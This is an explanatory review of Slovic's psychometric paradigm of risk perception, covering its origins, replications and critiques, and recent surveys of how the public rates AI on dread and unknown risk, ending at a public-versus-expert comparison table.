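# Slovic's psychometric paradigm and public perceptions of AI risk

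## What did Slovic and his colleagues find, and how?

Psychologists use the psychometric paradigm to find out what people mean when they call something risky. They ask people to rate many hazards on many scales, such as how new a danger is or how likely a mishap is to kill, and then use statistics to look for a pattern behind the ratings. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists at Decision Research in Eugene, Oregon, developed the method in the late 1970s, when much of the public disagreed with technical experts about nuclear power. Their best-known result is that lay people's judgments of risk follow certain qualities of a hazard, above all the dread it evokes, more closely than the number of people it kills. Hundreds of studies have since drawn on the idea, on subjects from avian flu to genetically modified food, according to *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman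 and Weber, 2016). More recently, researchers have also applied it to artificial intelligence.

### Starr's question

The work grew out of a question that the engineer Chauncey Starr took up in 1969: how safe is safe enough? Starr proposed to answer it by looking at the risks society already tolerates. He assumed that trial and error had brought each activity close to the best balance of risk and benefit, so accident records and economic data would show which trade-offs people accept. He plotted the risk of death from a handful of activities against the monetary value of their benefits, with one curve for voluntary risks and another for involuntary ones. The curves lay about a factor of 1,000 apart, and Starr inferred that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly that many times as great as involuntary ones. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*,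 give the example of skiing and food preservatives: if both brought the same benefit, people would tolerate a thousand times as much risk from skiing. Starr also concluded that acceptable risk grows with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be about eight times as deadly.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, worried that other writers were citing these relationships almost as laws of behaviour. They fitted new curves to Starr's data and found that voluntary risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit instead of the third, while involuntary risk rose with about the sixth. The two curves crossed, so there was no constant ratio between them, whether 1,000 or any other number. The involuntary curve was based on four data points. One of them, natural hazards, had no benefit value and was placed arbitrarily along the axis. The others depended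 heavily on Starr's assumptions. For example, he put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, while an equally defensible method gave about $100.

Better data would not have fixed the other defect, which was that accident records show the actual risk rather than the risk people thought they were taking. If someone accepted a danger based on bad information, their choice is little evidence of what they would accept with good information. Because of such doubts, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two co-authors asked people directly, and published the results in a 1978 paper that took Starr's question as its title.

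### The questionnaire

Slovic and his colleagues surveyed 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. Each got the same list of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, bicycles, surgery and food colouring. Some respondents judged the benefits to society and others judged the risks. Those who judged risk had to consider the chance of dying as a consequence of each item, including indirect consequences. For electricity, they had to consider the dangers to coal miners as well as electrocution.

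Participants first sorted the items from least to most risky. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 12 meant 20 percent riskier than that item and a 200 meant 20 times as risky. The researchers urged people to cross-check their numbers and adjust them until they believed them. In the instructions, which Fox-Glassman and Weber reproduce, the researchers called the task "difficult, if not impossible" and compared it to voting on legislation about nuclear power or highway safety, where nobody has all the facts either.

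Next, respondents marked each risk as too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be, and wrote down how many times safer or riskier the item ought to become. Last, they rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales, each of which measured one risk characteristic:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes immediately or later
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
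- how precisely science knows it
- whether skill or diligence can avert the harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at the level of a gut reaction
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The researchers then averaged the answers across people, leaving one average per hazard on each scale. Everything that follows depends on comparing these averages, an approach known as cross-hazard analysis. Averaging evens out careless answers and personal habits in using the scales, and it gives a steady picture of how hazards differ, but it discards the differences between people.

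### Rankings and death counts

*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared four groups: League members, college students, members of the Active Club (a business and professional group), and experts on risk. Some of their rankings of the 30 items, with 1 as the riskiest, are shown below.

| Item | Experts | League | Students | Active Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
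| Motor vehicles | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Handguns | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Smoking | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Police work | 17 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Mountain climbing | 29 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 9 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Swimming | 10 | 19 | 30 | 17 |
| X-rays | 7 | 22 | 17 | 24 |
| Vaccinations | 25 | 30 | 29 | 29 |

The best-known disagreement is over nuclear power, which lay people rated riskier than the experts did. But the experts rated X-rays, swimming and ordinary electric power much riskier than the lay groups did. The lay groups also disagreed with one another. The Active Club ranked nuclear power eighth, behind handguns, motorcycles and cars.

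A simple explanation would be that lay people have the death counts wrong. To test this, the researchers compared perceived risk with the best technical estimates of annual deaths, which they could find for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to equate risk with annual fatalities. The correlation was .92, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise together in a perfect line and 0 means no linear relation. For the three lay groups, it was between .50 and .62.

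Lay people have a fair idea of how common different causes of death are. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked students and League of Women Voters members to estimate the frequency of 41 causes of death. People usually knew which causes were the most and least common, but they overestimated rare ones and underestimated common ones. They also thought that accidents kill as many people as diseases, though diseases kill about 15 times as many. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, trace such errors partly to availability, the habit of judging an event frequent if examples come easily to mind. The estimates also depended on which figure people heard first. Respondents told that 50,000 Americans a year die in motor vehicle accidents gave estimates up to five times as high as those told that 1,000 die by electrocution.

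Lay people do misjudge how many deaths a hazard causes, sometimes by a lot. But their ratings of "risk" differed from their own estimates of deaths as well as from the official ones, so they were basing those ratings on something other than the number of deaths.

### Disasters

One possible explanation was the number of deaths people expected in a disastrous year. The researchers had asked respondents to estimate the deaths in an average year and how many times higher the toll would be if next year were disastrous. Multiplying the two gives each person's estimate for a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40 percent of respondents' answers implied more than 10,000 deaths, and more than a quarter implied 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, the US government's main assessment of reactor accidents, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with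 odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against one occurring in a given year across 100 reactors.

The comparison is less damning than it looks. A count of prompt deaths leaves out the cancers that come later. The official reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study were also certain that it had understated its margins of error, though they could not say by how much. And the respondents were estimating how bad a disastrous year would be, not how likely one was. Their answers do show that many people had a catastrophe in mind when they rated nuclear power. *Rating the Risks* attributes much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll to its potential for disaster.

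For most of the other 29 items, such as power mowers, though, disasters are barely relevant. A fuller explanation had to come from the nine characteristics.

Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of the scale on every relevant characteristic. People saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. They rated X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar, less dreaded and less likely to kill. Across all 30 items, the ratings of dread and lethality correlated closely with lay judgments of risk. Combined with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, these ratings predicted the risk judgments of League members and students almost perfectly (a correlation of .95).

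The experts gave much the same ratings as the lay people on the nine scales. Both groups rated nuclear power as new, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. But only the lay people treated these qualities as part of its risk; the experts' judgments of risk were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics.

Voluntariness, the basis of Starr's thousandfold ratio, had little relation to perceived risk. In the pooled answers of 95 lay people, Slovic and colleagues found that perceived risk correlated .71 with the likelihood that a mishap is fatal, .68 with dread, .30 with catastrophic potential and −.05 with voluntariness. This does not quite refute Starr, who was writing about which risks people accept, not how large they think the risks are. He was partly right about acceptance. The 1978 respondents considered most current risks too high, but when they adjusted each risk to the level they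 would accept, they allowed more risk where they saw more benefit. Voluntariness seemed to affect how much risk they allowed, but so did familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, fairness and knowledge.

### From nine scales to two

Many of the characteristics were correlated. For instance, risks that people take voluntarily also tended to be well known and controllable. Scales that correlate like this may be measuring the same thing, and factor analysis is a statistical method for finding out how many separate things they measure.

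An invented example shows the idea. Suppose that people rate four hazards on four scales from 1 to 7, and that the averages are these:

| | Dreaded | Kills many at once | New | Unknown to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Food dye | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Novel reactor | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Bicycle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two columns are strongly correlated (.98), and so are the last two. Correlations between columns from different pairs are weak, between 0 and −.2. Two numbers per hazard therefore hold almost as much information as all four. The average of the first pair gives a hazard's horizontal position on a graph, and the average of the second gives its vertical position. The dam is at (6.5, 1.5), the dye at (1.5, 6), the reactor at (6, 6.5) and the bicycle at (2, 2).

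Real ratings are messier, so researchers use a computer to find the combinations. *Rating the Risks* used principal components analysis with varimax rotation. This procedure first finds the weighted mix of all nine scales that captures the most variation between hazards. It then finds a second mix, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation. Rotation turns these two axes until each scale belongs mainly to one of them. The researchers then name each axis based on the scales that belong to it, so "dread risk" is an interpretation, though a reasonable one.

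Two factors were enough for the nine scales, and they appeared to be the same in all four groups, experts included. The map took its best-known form in *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic's article in *Science*, which placed 81 hazards by their ratings on 18 characteristics. Its horizontal axis is dread risk, which combines dread, lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The vertical axis, unknown risk, combines being unobservable, new, delayed in effect, and unknown to science and to those exposed. (With only nine scales, dread risk had been a narrower thing, made up of catastrophe, fatality and the gut feeling itself.)

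Radioactive waste, nuclear reactor accidents and DNA technology score high on both dread and unknown risk. Microwave ovens and water chlorination score high only on unknown risk, while large dams, nerve gas and coal mining accidents score high only on dread. Bicycles and power mowers score low on both.

Dread risk predicts perceived risk much better than unknown risk, which adds little to the prediction. The higher a hazard scores on dread risk, the more people want its risks reduced and favour strict regulation to reduce them. Experts' judgments of risk are much less closely related to the two axes, as expected given that they judge risk by annual deaths.

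These results depend partly on the questionnaire. Splitting a hazard into parts, such as nuclear power into uranium mining, waste transport and reactor accidents, barely changed the factors, but changing the task made more of a difference. When Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people how similar two hazards were, people judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, even though its profile on the rating scales is quite different. When Timothy Earle and Michael Lindell let people describe industrial hazards in their own words, nobody mentioned future generations, a concern people readily express when asked about it on a rating scale. Slovic and colleagues accepted the point and wrote that there is "no universal cognitive map". The two factors reliably describe how people sort hazards when researchers give them a particular set of qualities to consider, but this doesn't show that people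 ordinarily think about hazards in terms of those two factors.

### Accidents as warnings

Unknown risk is a weak predictor of perceived risk, but it is better at explaining how society reacts to accidents. Safety analysts had long asked how to weigh one accident that kills N people against N accidents that kill one person each. They commonly modeled an accident's harm to society as N raised to some power *a*, with *a* greater than 1, so that a single accident with 100 deaths counts for more than 100 accidents with one death each.

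The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania does not fit any formula of that type. It killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancers. With N = 0, the formula predicts zero social cost, but the accident led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and higher construction costs, which together far outweighed the direct damage.

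Slovic and colleagues proposed that the missing factor was information. An accident has high signal value if people take it as a warning that similar or worse accidents may follow. In a first, small test, 21 women judged ten imaginary accidents. Some had high death tolls but gave little information about future accidents, such as a bus that skids on ice (27 killed) or a meteorite that hits a stadium (4,000 killed). Others killed few people but pointed to a fault that could recur, such as a partial reactor meltdown (1 killed) or a steering failure in a new model of car (3 killed). How much suffering the women attributed to each accident depended on the number of dead. Their own worry, and the effort they wanted society to put into investigation and prevention, depended on how informative the accident was, not on the death toll.

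The second study related signal value to a hazard's position on the map. The researchers picked 30 hazards from all four corners and had 78 university students imagine an accident with one or two deaths from each. The students rated how far the accident would serve as a warning signal for society. Averaged by hazard, the ratings correlated .58 with dread risk, .71 with unknown risk, and .92 with the two factors combined. If two factors are uncorrelated with each other, the square of their combined correlation is the sum of the squares of their separate correlations. Here, .58² + .71² is about .84, whose square root is .92. The factors therefore contribute separately, and a small accident is most alarming when it involves a technology that people both dread and do not understand.

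The correlation of .92 was calculated from group averages for 30 hazards chosen to spread across the map, and both features push correlations up. Signal value also correlated .94 with the students' ratings of how serious an accident would be, which may mean only that the same students gave nearly the same answer to two similar questions. The researchers had the Three Mile Island accident in mind when they framed the hypothesis, so the accident illustrates signal value but does not test it. Some people took the accident as proof that a catastrophic meltdown could happen, while others became more confident in the reactor's safety systems because they had contained the damage.

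### Whose mistake?

From early on, Slovic and his co-authors resisted treating the death counts as the truth and public dread as a distortion of it. Experts also misjudge when they run out of data. *Facts vs. Fears* describes seven internationally known engineers who predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the right answer, and none of the seven ranges contained it. With reactors, the numbers were so small and the experience so short that nobody could check the calculations against a record of actual accidents. *Facts vs. Fears* takes no side on whether supporters or opponents of nuclear power had the more accurate view of its overall risk.

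Part of the disagreement is also about values, which no accident record could settle. An expert on reactors has no special standing to decide whether a thousand deaths in one afternoon are worse than a thousand spread over a year, or whether a danger that people cannot refuse should count for more than one they choose. In the 1987 article, Slovic concluded that public attitudes contain "wisdom as well as error". He wrote that lay people sometimes lack information about hazards, but their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that expert assessments usually leave out.

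## Does the finding hold up?

Slovic based his defence of the public on questionnaires that small groups of Americans filled in during the late 1970s. Researchers have since repeated the studies with other people, hazards and statistical methods. Dread has held up well as an explanation of why the public rates some hazards as riskier than others, but it is much worse at explaining why one person fears a hazard more than another person does. Unknown risk was a weak predictor from the start.

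### Unknown risk

In the original data that Slovic and colleagues pooled from 95 lay people, perceived risk correlated .68 with dread, but only .24 in absolute value with each knowledge scale and .05 with newness. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so dread accounts for about 46 percent of the variation in perceived risk between hazards, and each knowledge scale for about 6 percent.

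Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, of whom 33 rated risk and the rest rated benefits. The ranking of the same 30 items by risk had changed little in 35 years (a correlation of .83 with the old one). Two factors again summarised the nine scales, but dread raised perceived risk about as much as unfamiliarity lowered it.

This is not very surprising, because handguns, smoking, fire fighting, police work and cars all came near the top of the list, and people know these dangers well. The list also had no items that were rated as poorly understood by science. On a scale from 1 (science knows the risk precisely) to 7 (science does not know the risk), the least understood item was food colouring, at 3.23. Nuclear power scored 2.47. A list like this can't show how people would judge a danger that scientists don't understand.

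Two other results from 2013 are only weak evidence against the original account. When the researchers put all nine scales into one regression, which estimates the effect of each with the others held constant, dread and severity (how likely a mishap is to be fatal) no longer predicted perceived risk. However, the scales overlap heavily (newness and lack of knowledge among those exposed correlated at .86), and 30 hazards are too few to separate their effects reliably. The same regression implied that people see hazards as riskier if they can control them.

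In 1978, people also wanted the biggest safety improvements for the hazards they considered riskiest, but this relationship disappeared in 2013. The 2013 answers are odd, though. The average respondent wanted skiing to become at least seven times safer and thought that handguns and smoking were about as safe as they needed to be.

### Averages and individuals

All of these results compare hazards by their average ratings. To see what averages can hide, suppose four people rate three hazards from 1 to 7. Each cell gives a person's dread rating, then their risk rating.

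| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Large dam | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Reactor | 5, 5 | 5, 7 | 7, 5 | 7, 7 | 6, 6 |

In the last column, the correlation between dread and perceived risk across hazards is 1. But for each hazard (the reactor, the bicycle and the dam), the correlation across the four people is zero. For example, Ana and Ben dread the reactor equally, but Ben thinks it is riskier. Cleo dreads it more than Ben does but thinks it is less risky.

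Comparing people's ratings of a single hazard is called within-hazard analysis. Slovic and colleagues tried it on their 95 lay people, one hazard at a time, and the correlations with perceived risk fell sharply:

| | Across 30 hazards | Within hazards (average) | Nuclear power | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | .68 | .19 | .24 | .07 |
| Severity | .71 | .26 | .37 | .16 |
| Catastrophic potential | .30 | .11 | .32 | .08 |
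| Desire for risk reduction | .81 | .43 | .58 | .48 |

In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg criticises the psychometric model mainly for an ecological fallacy, which is drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. He writes that the model explains about 20 percent of the variance in perceived risk at the individual level, not the 60 percent or more that the averages suggest. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, he adds that the many successful replications prove little because nearly all of them used the same misleading method.

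Slovic and colleagues had anticipated much of this. Without averaging, careless answers weaken the correlations. People's habits in using the scales can do the same, but the researchers had already adjusted for these, so they probably explain little of the drop. Correlations can also be weak because opinions vary too little. If everybody gives nuclear power the top score for dread, then dread can't explain why some people rate it riskier than others do, even if dread is why they all consider it very risky.

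Some evidence supports the uniformity argument. Gerald Gardner and colleagues looked for people who would disagree about nuclear power. Their 367 respondents included Sierra Club members, Rotary Club members, carwash attendants, students and nuclear engineers. Among them, perceived risk was related to many of the same characteristics as in the cross-hazard studies. This shows that the characteristics can separate people whose views are far apart, though a sample picked for disagreement will overstate how well they separate people in the general public. Slovic and colleagues claimed only "modest support" from their own reanalysis.

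Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, noticed that the critics had usually changed two things at once. They stopped averaging people's ratings, and they compared people instead of hazards. In the invented table, each of the four people rates risk exactly in line with dread across the three hazards, but Ben gives higher risk ratings than Ana for the same dread, and Cleo gives lower ones than Dev. The correlation between dread and risk within a single hazard can therefore be weak even if every person uses dread to tell hazards apart.

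Estimates of how much the model explains about individuals also vary. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reports that the usual factors account for individuals better than researchers had thought. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996) surveyed 201 people in Norfolk, England, for *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks* and found that the nine characteristics explained up to half of the variance between individuals in some cases.

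Sjöberg's criticism leaves the original finding intact, because that finding was about differences between hazards. But it does rule out using the map, as people often do, to infer differences between individuals. Even if the public as a whole dreads a technology and rates it as very risky, the people who dread it most may not be the ones who consider it riskiest.

### How many factors?

The number of factors depends on what researchers ask about. Several early studies found a third factor, the number of people exposed to a risk. The order of the first two also changed between studies. Unknown risk captured the most variation with 30 hazards and nine scales, but according to *Risk Perception in Poland*, dread risk captured the most with 90 hazards and 18 scales.

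The largest test so far uses the Basel Risk Norms, ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, from vaccination to artificial intelligence. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, had 1,506 people rate how risky these were and a separate sample of 2,360 people rate them on the nine characteristics. Using separate samples avoids a problem in the older studies, where the same people often gave both kinds of rating, so some of the correlation could have come from each person answering similar questions in similar ways.

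The strongest component in the nine ratings correlated .82 with perceived risk. It included dread and fatality, as expected from Slovic's map, but was also related to newness and lack of knowledge, which belong on the map's other axis. The second component did not match Slovic's unknown-risk dimension and explained only slightly more variation than the third, fourth or fifth. The ratings seem to have one strong dimension and several weak ones. The choice of hazards may partly explain this, since the Basel list consists of words and two-word phrases that people could regard as risks, a much looser collection than Slovic's technologies and activities.

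Even so, the nine ratings together explained 81.8 percent of the variance in perceived risk, in tests on items that the researchers had held back when fitting the model. The questions from 1978 were well chosen, even if two factors are too simple a summary of the answers. (These are averages again, so the figure says nothing about individuals.)

*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), published in the *Journal of Risk Research*, covers only four risks: the COVID-19 pandemic, the mpox outbreak, and the vaccines against each. Dread, fatality and catastrophic impact grouped together for all four, and so did the two knowledge scales. But for two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor.

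Voluntariness and control have moved between factors from study to study. In 1978, both belonged mainly to unknown risk. On the 1987 map, lack of control was part of dread risk. It was again in the 2013 replication, while voluntariness was split almost evenly between the two factors. One study's "dread" score may therefore measure something broader or narrower than another's, depending on whether it includes control.

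### Culture, trust and nature

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had a more basic objection. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), they argued that psychologists were ignoring the social processes that decide which dangers a society fears and which it overlooks. Their cultural theory of risk starts from how people live together. It asks how far a person's group shapes their choices, and how far rules and ranks do, which gives four types:

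- Hierarchists value order, trust the authorities to manage technology, and worry about threats to the social order such as crime.
- Egalitarians distrust concentrated power and fear the dangers they associate with it, such as nuclear power.
- Individualists worry most about limits on their freedom to bargain and compete.
- Fatalists live under rules that others make and see themselves as outsiders.

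On this view, how dreadful a hazard seems depends on people's values, not just on the hazard. An egalitarian and a hierarchist can disagree about the same reactor because they have different views about who should hold power. This would explain why individuals differ over the same hazard, which a map of average ratings can't show.

In the Norfolk survey, each worldview was associated with the pattern of fears that cultural theory predicts. But worldviews explained at most 14 percent of the variance in perceived risk, compared with up to 50 percent for the psychometric ratings. This comparison is a little unfair to cultural theory, because asking people how much they dread nuclear power is already close to asking how risky they think it is, while questions about fairness or authority are much less directly related to risk. Worldviews might also influence how much people dread something, and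 Marris and colleagues recommend using the two approaches together. Still, worldviews explained too little of the variance to replace the nine psychometric characteristics.

Trust is another proposed explanation for perceived risk, but Sjöberg reports that it typically accounts for only about 10 percent of the variance. Slovic took up the idea around 1990that people who trust the experts and companies in charge of a technology might accept assurances that its risks are small. Some residents of Swedish towns that voted against a nuclear waste site did not particularly distrust the industry or its experts. Sjöberg suspected that they doubted science itself, and he later found that the belief that science doesn't have all the answers mattered more than distrust of organisations.

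Sjöberg had more success with a moral idea, the belief that a technology tampers with nature. In *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (2000), he studied nuclear waste and a possible disaster like Chernobyl. This belief predicted perceived risk much better than the psychometric dimensions did, and the dimensions lost most or all of their predictive power when he put them in the same regression. But a person who agrees that nuclear power tampers with nature may simply be expressing their opposition to it in different words.

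### Deaths and fairness

In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman revisited the question of why public concern about risks doesn't follow the number of people they kill. He showed 3,000 Americans pairs of risks from a list of 100 and asked questions such as which of the two killed more people, which was more unfair to its victims, and which the government had more responsibility to reduce. A risk's score on each question was the share of its comparisons in which respondents chose it.

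People knew roughly which risks were the deadliest. Their ranking correlated .82 with the official death counts, though comparing pairs can't show whether they exaggerated the absolute numbers. But they gave deaths little weight when choosing what the government should spend money on. Perceived harm alone explained 33 percent of the variation in spending priorities, while a model that included fairness and government responsibility explained 83 percent. Terrorism ranked third in priority but only 51st in perceived deaths. It ranked second for unfairness to its victims, behind child abuse, and second for government responsibility, behind nuclear war.

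Friedman concludes that values influence spending priorities more than mistakes about facts do. Spending priority is different from perceived risk, though, since someone can think without contradiction that smoking is riskier than terrorism and still want the government to spend more on terrorism. His results therefore support the older claim that lay people care about more than the number of deaths, but they point to fairness as the main reason. Worry about a risk, the closest thing in his survey to dread, did not reliably predict people's priorities after controlling for their other answers.

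Friedman's list also included artificial intelligence. In this survey, which predates ChatGPT, it ranked 88th in priority, 90th in worry and 97th in potential for disaster.

### The missing experts

The claim that experts equate risk with annual deaths has held up less well than the claims about lay people. Wright, Bolger and Rowe point out in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* that the early evidence on how accurately experts judge risk came from a mixed group of just 15 experts. Sjöberg adds that these were professional risk assessors rating all kinds of hazards, not specialists in each one. In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. In later studies, a larger problem than sample size was that the experts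 also differed from the public in social background, which is itself related to perceived risk.

Sjöberg and his colleagues found a more specific pattern when they studied real specialists. Nuclear experts rated the risks of nuclear power much lower than the public did, but they agreed with the public about radon, a natural radioactive gas. Food experts also rated some food risks lower than the public did, but not those outside their responsibility. Sjöberg found that experts' judgments were otherwise structured much like the public's. This suggests that experts and the public may have disagreed about nuclear power less because they defined risk differently than because the experts were in charge of the reactors.

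### Dread as a feeling

Slovic later treated dread less as one quality on a list and more as a feeling that guides judgment. In the affect heuristic, an idea he developed with Melissa Finucane and others, people consult their overall good or bad feeling about something when they judge its risks and benefits. Someone with a bad feeling about nuclear power tends to see its risks as large and its benefits as small, without having worked out either.

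If people judge risk and benefit by a single feeling, perceived risks and benefits should move in opposite directions. Across the 30 hazards, they didn't in either 1978 or 2013. But those were average ratings, and different people rated the risks and the benefits. When Tiemann and Tiemann looked at individuals in 1983, they found one group who saw beneficial activities as safe and useless ones as dangerous, as the affect heuristic predicts. Another group saw some activities as both very risky and very beneficial. A single feeling may therefore determine both judgments for only some people.

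Hussain and colleagues also compared perceived risk in the Basel data with existing ratings of words on qualities such as fear, anger and pleasantness. Perceived risk was more closely related to these emotional qualities than to how common or concrete a word is. The nine psychometric characteristics accounted for much, but not all, of this relationship with emotion, so the classic questionnaire probably doesn't measure everything people feel about a hazard.

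None of this shows whether dread or the judgment of risk comes first. In Slovic's later account, people judge a hazard to be risky because they dread it. Sjöberg thinks it more likely that people first decide something is dangerous, perhaps after reading about an accident, and then come to dread it. Either account would produce the correlation of .68. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change how people feel about a hazard without telling them anything new about its dangers, and see whether their risk ratings change.

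## Where does AI fall on dread and unknown risk?

Very few researchers have asked people to rate AI on the classic risk characteristics. The clearest result comes from Italy, where workers placed generative AI slightly above the middle on both dread and unknown risk. Other papers cite Slovic but measure something else, or place AI on these two dimensions without collecting any ratings.

### Generative AI among digital threats

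Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in information technology. The workers rated seven digital hazards from 1 to 7 for overall risk and on nine characteristics. The researchers averaged five of these characteristics (lack of control, number of people exposed, terror, fatal consequences and involuntary exposure) into a dread score. The other four made up the unknown-risk score. They were delayed effects, newness, how little workers know about the risk, and how little experts know about it.

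| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread risk | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI had the highest unknown-risk score by almost a point. The researchers sorted people into four groups by their rating patterns, and AI was the least known hazard in every group, including the one with the highest self-rated expertise in cybersecurity. The high score therefore can't be explained only by respondents who knew little about computers.

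The dread result is less clear. Carbone and colleagues put generative AI in the high-dread part of the map, but its score of 4.39 is close to the scale's midpoint of 4, and three of the other six hazards scored higher. The score also includes the number of people exposed, which several early studies treated as a separate factor. Generative AI is so widely used that this item could have raised its dread score even if nobody found the technology frightening. The questionnaire also left out catastrophic potential, the most important of the original nine scales for finding out whether people associate AI with disaster.

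Dread also doesn't explain AI's low risk rating well. Respondents dreaded AI slightly more than phishing but considered phishing far riskier. The descriptions they read may be part of the reason. The phishing description mentioned cybercriminals who break into computer systems and demand a ransom, while the generative AI description mentioned original images, texts and videos, with ChatGPT and Gemini among the examples, and no harm. Internet browsing, which had a similarly harmless description, was the only item with a lower risk rating than generative AI.

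In the same study, respondents who dreaded generative AI more tended to consider it riskier. The correlation was .47, the strongest for any of the seven hazards. Dread thus explained about 22 percent of the variance in perceived risk, close to the 20 percent that Sjöberg gives for individuals in general. Unknown risk had practically no correlation with perceived risk (−.05). Respondents found generative AI unfamiliar, but those who found it more unfamiliar did not tend to consider it riskier.

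### Ratings from before ChatGPT

The Basel Risk Norms include ratings of "artificial intelligence" on all nine original characteristics. Hussain and colleagues don't report its scores separately in their article, but the project's open dataset includes the ratings for individual items. Each person rated only 20 items, so an average of about 47 people rated each item.

Those ratings would be most useful as a baseline, because data collection ended on 10 October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out. Friedman's survey, in which AI ranked near the bottom for potential for disaster, is another pre-ChatGPT baseline. Finding out how catastrophic AI seems to people now would require a new survey.

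### Assumed positions

In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) call AI "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability". They cite earlier work for this claim and did not measure either characteristic themselves. They use the claim to explain why attitudes to AI and road safety might be related.

Their data came from a survey of 5,255 American adults in August 2024. Six of the nine questions about AI asked how concerned people were about specific problems, including job loss and inaccurate information. The other three asked whether people were more excited or concerned, whether they trusted AI with important decisions, and whether regulation had gone far enough. The researchers identified four groups from the answers. The largest (43 percent) was mostly "very concerned" about all six problems. A person can be very concerned about job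 loss without considering it new or uncontrollable, so these groups can't be placed on Slovic's map.

Rafe and colleagues also found that people who were more concerned about AI saw speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as bigger problems. Novelty can't explain this, because people have known about drunk drivers for a century. The researchers take it as evidence for cultural theory, since one worldview could shape both sets of fears. But the survey measured political ideology, not the worldviews that Douglas and Wildavsky described, and some people may choose stronger answers to any question.

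### Risks and benefits in Germany

Philipp Brauner and his colleagues at RWTH Aachen University borrowed Slovic's general idea of having people rate technologies on scales, but none of their scales measured dread or unknown risk. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024), they asked 1,100 Germans about 71 things that AI might do within ten years, such as raise living standards, create many jobs or consider humans a threat. Each person rated a random 15 of these on five six-point scales: how likely the development was, how risky for them personally, how harmful to society, how useful, and how positive or negative overall.

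The researchers then compared the 71 developments by their average ratings. Perceived benefit predicted the overall evaluation more strongly than perceived risk did, with standardised coefficients of .710 and −.504. If two developments seemed equally risky but one was a standard deviation higher in perceived benefit, its overall evaluation tended to be .71 standard deviations higher. Risk and benefit together explained 96.4 percent of the variance. Expected likelihood had no significant effect.

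Slovic wanted to explain perceived risk, whereas Brauner and his colleagues used perceived risk to explain something else, so their coefficients don't show what makes AI seem risky. The fit is nearly perfect partly because the questions are similar. Someone who calls a development useful has almost called it positive already. The result for likelihood doesn't show that people ignore probability. The survey asked them to evaluate each development on the assumption that it came true, so its likelihood shouldn't matter.

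Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, compared the public with 119 academic AI experts, who rated the same developments. In the revised version of the paper, the averages on a scale from −100 to 100 are:

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Perceived risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Perceived benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
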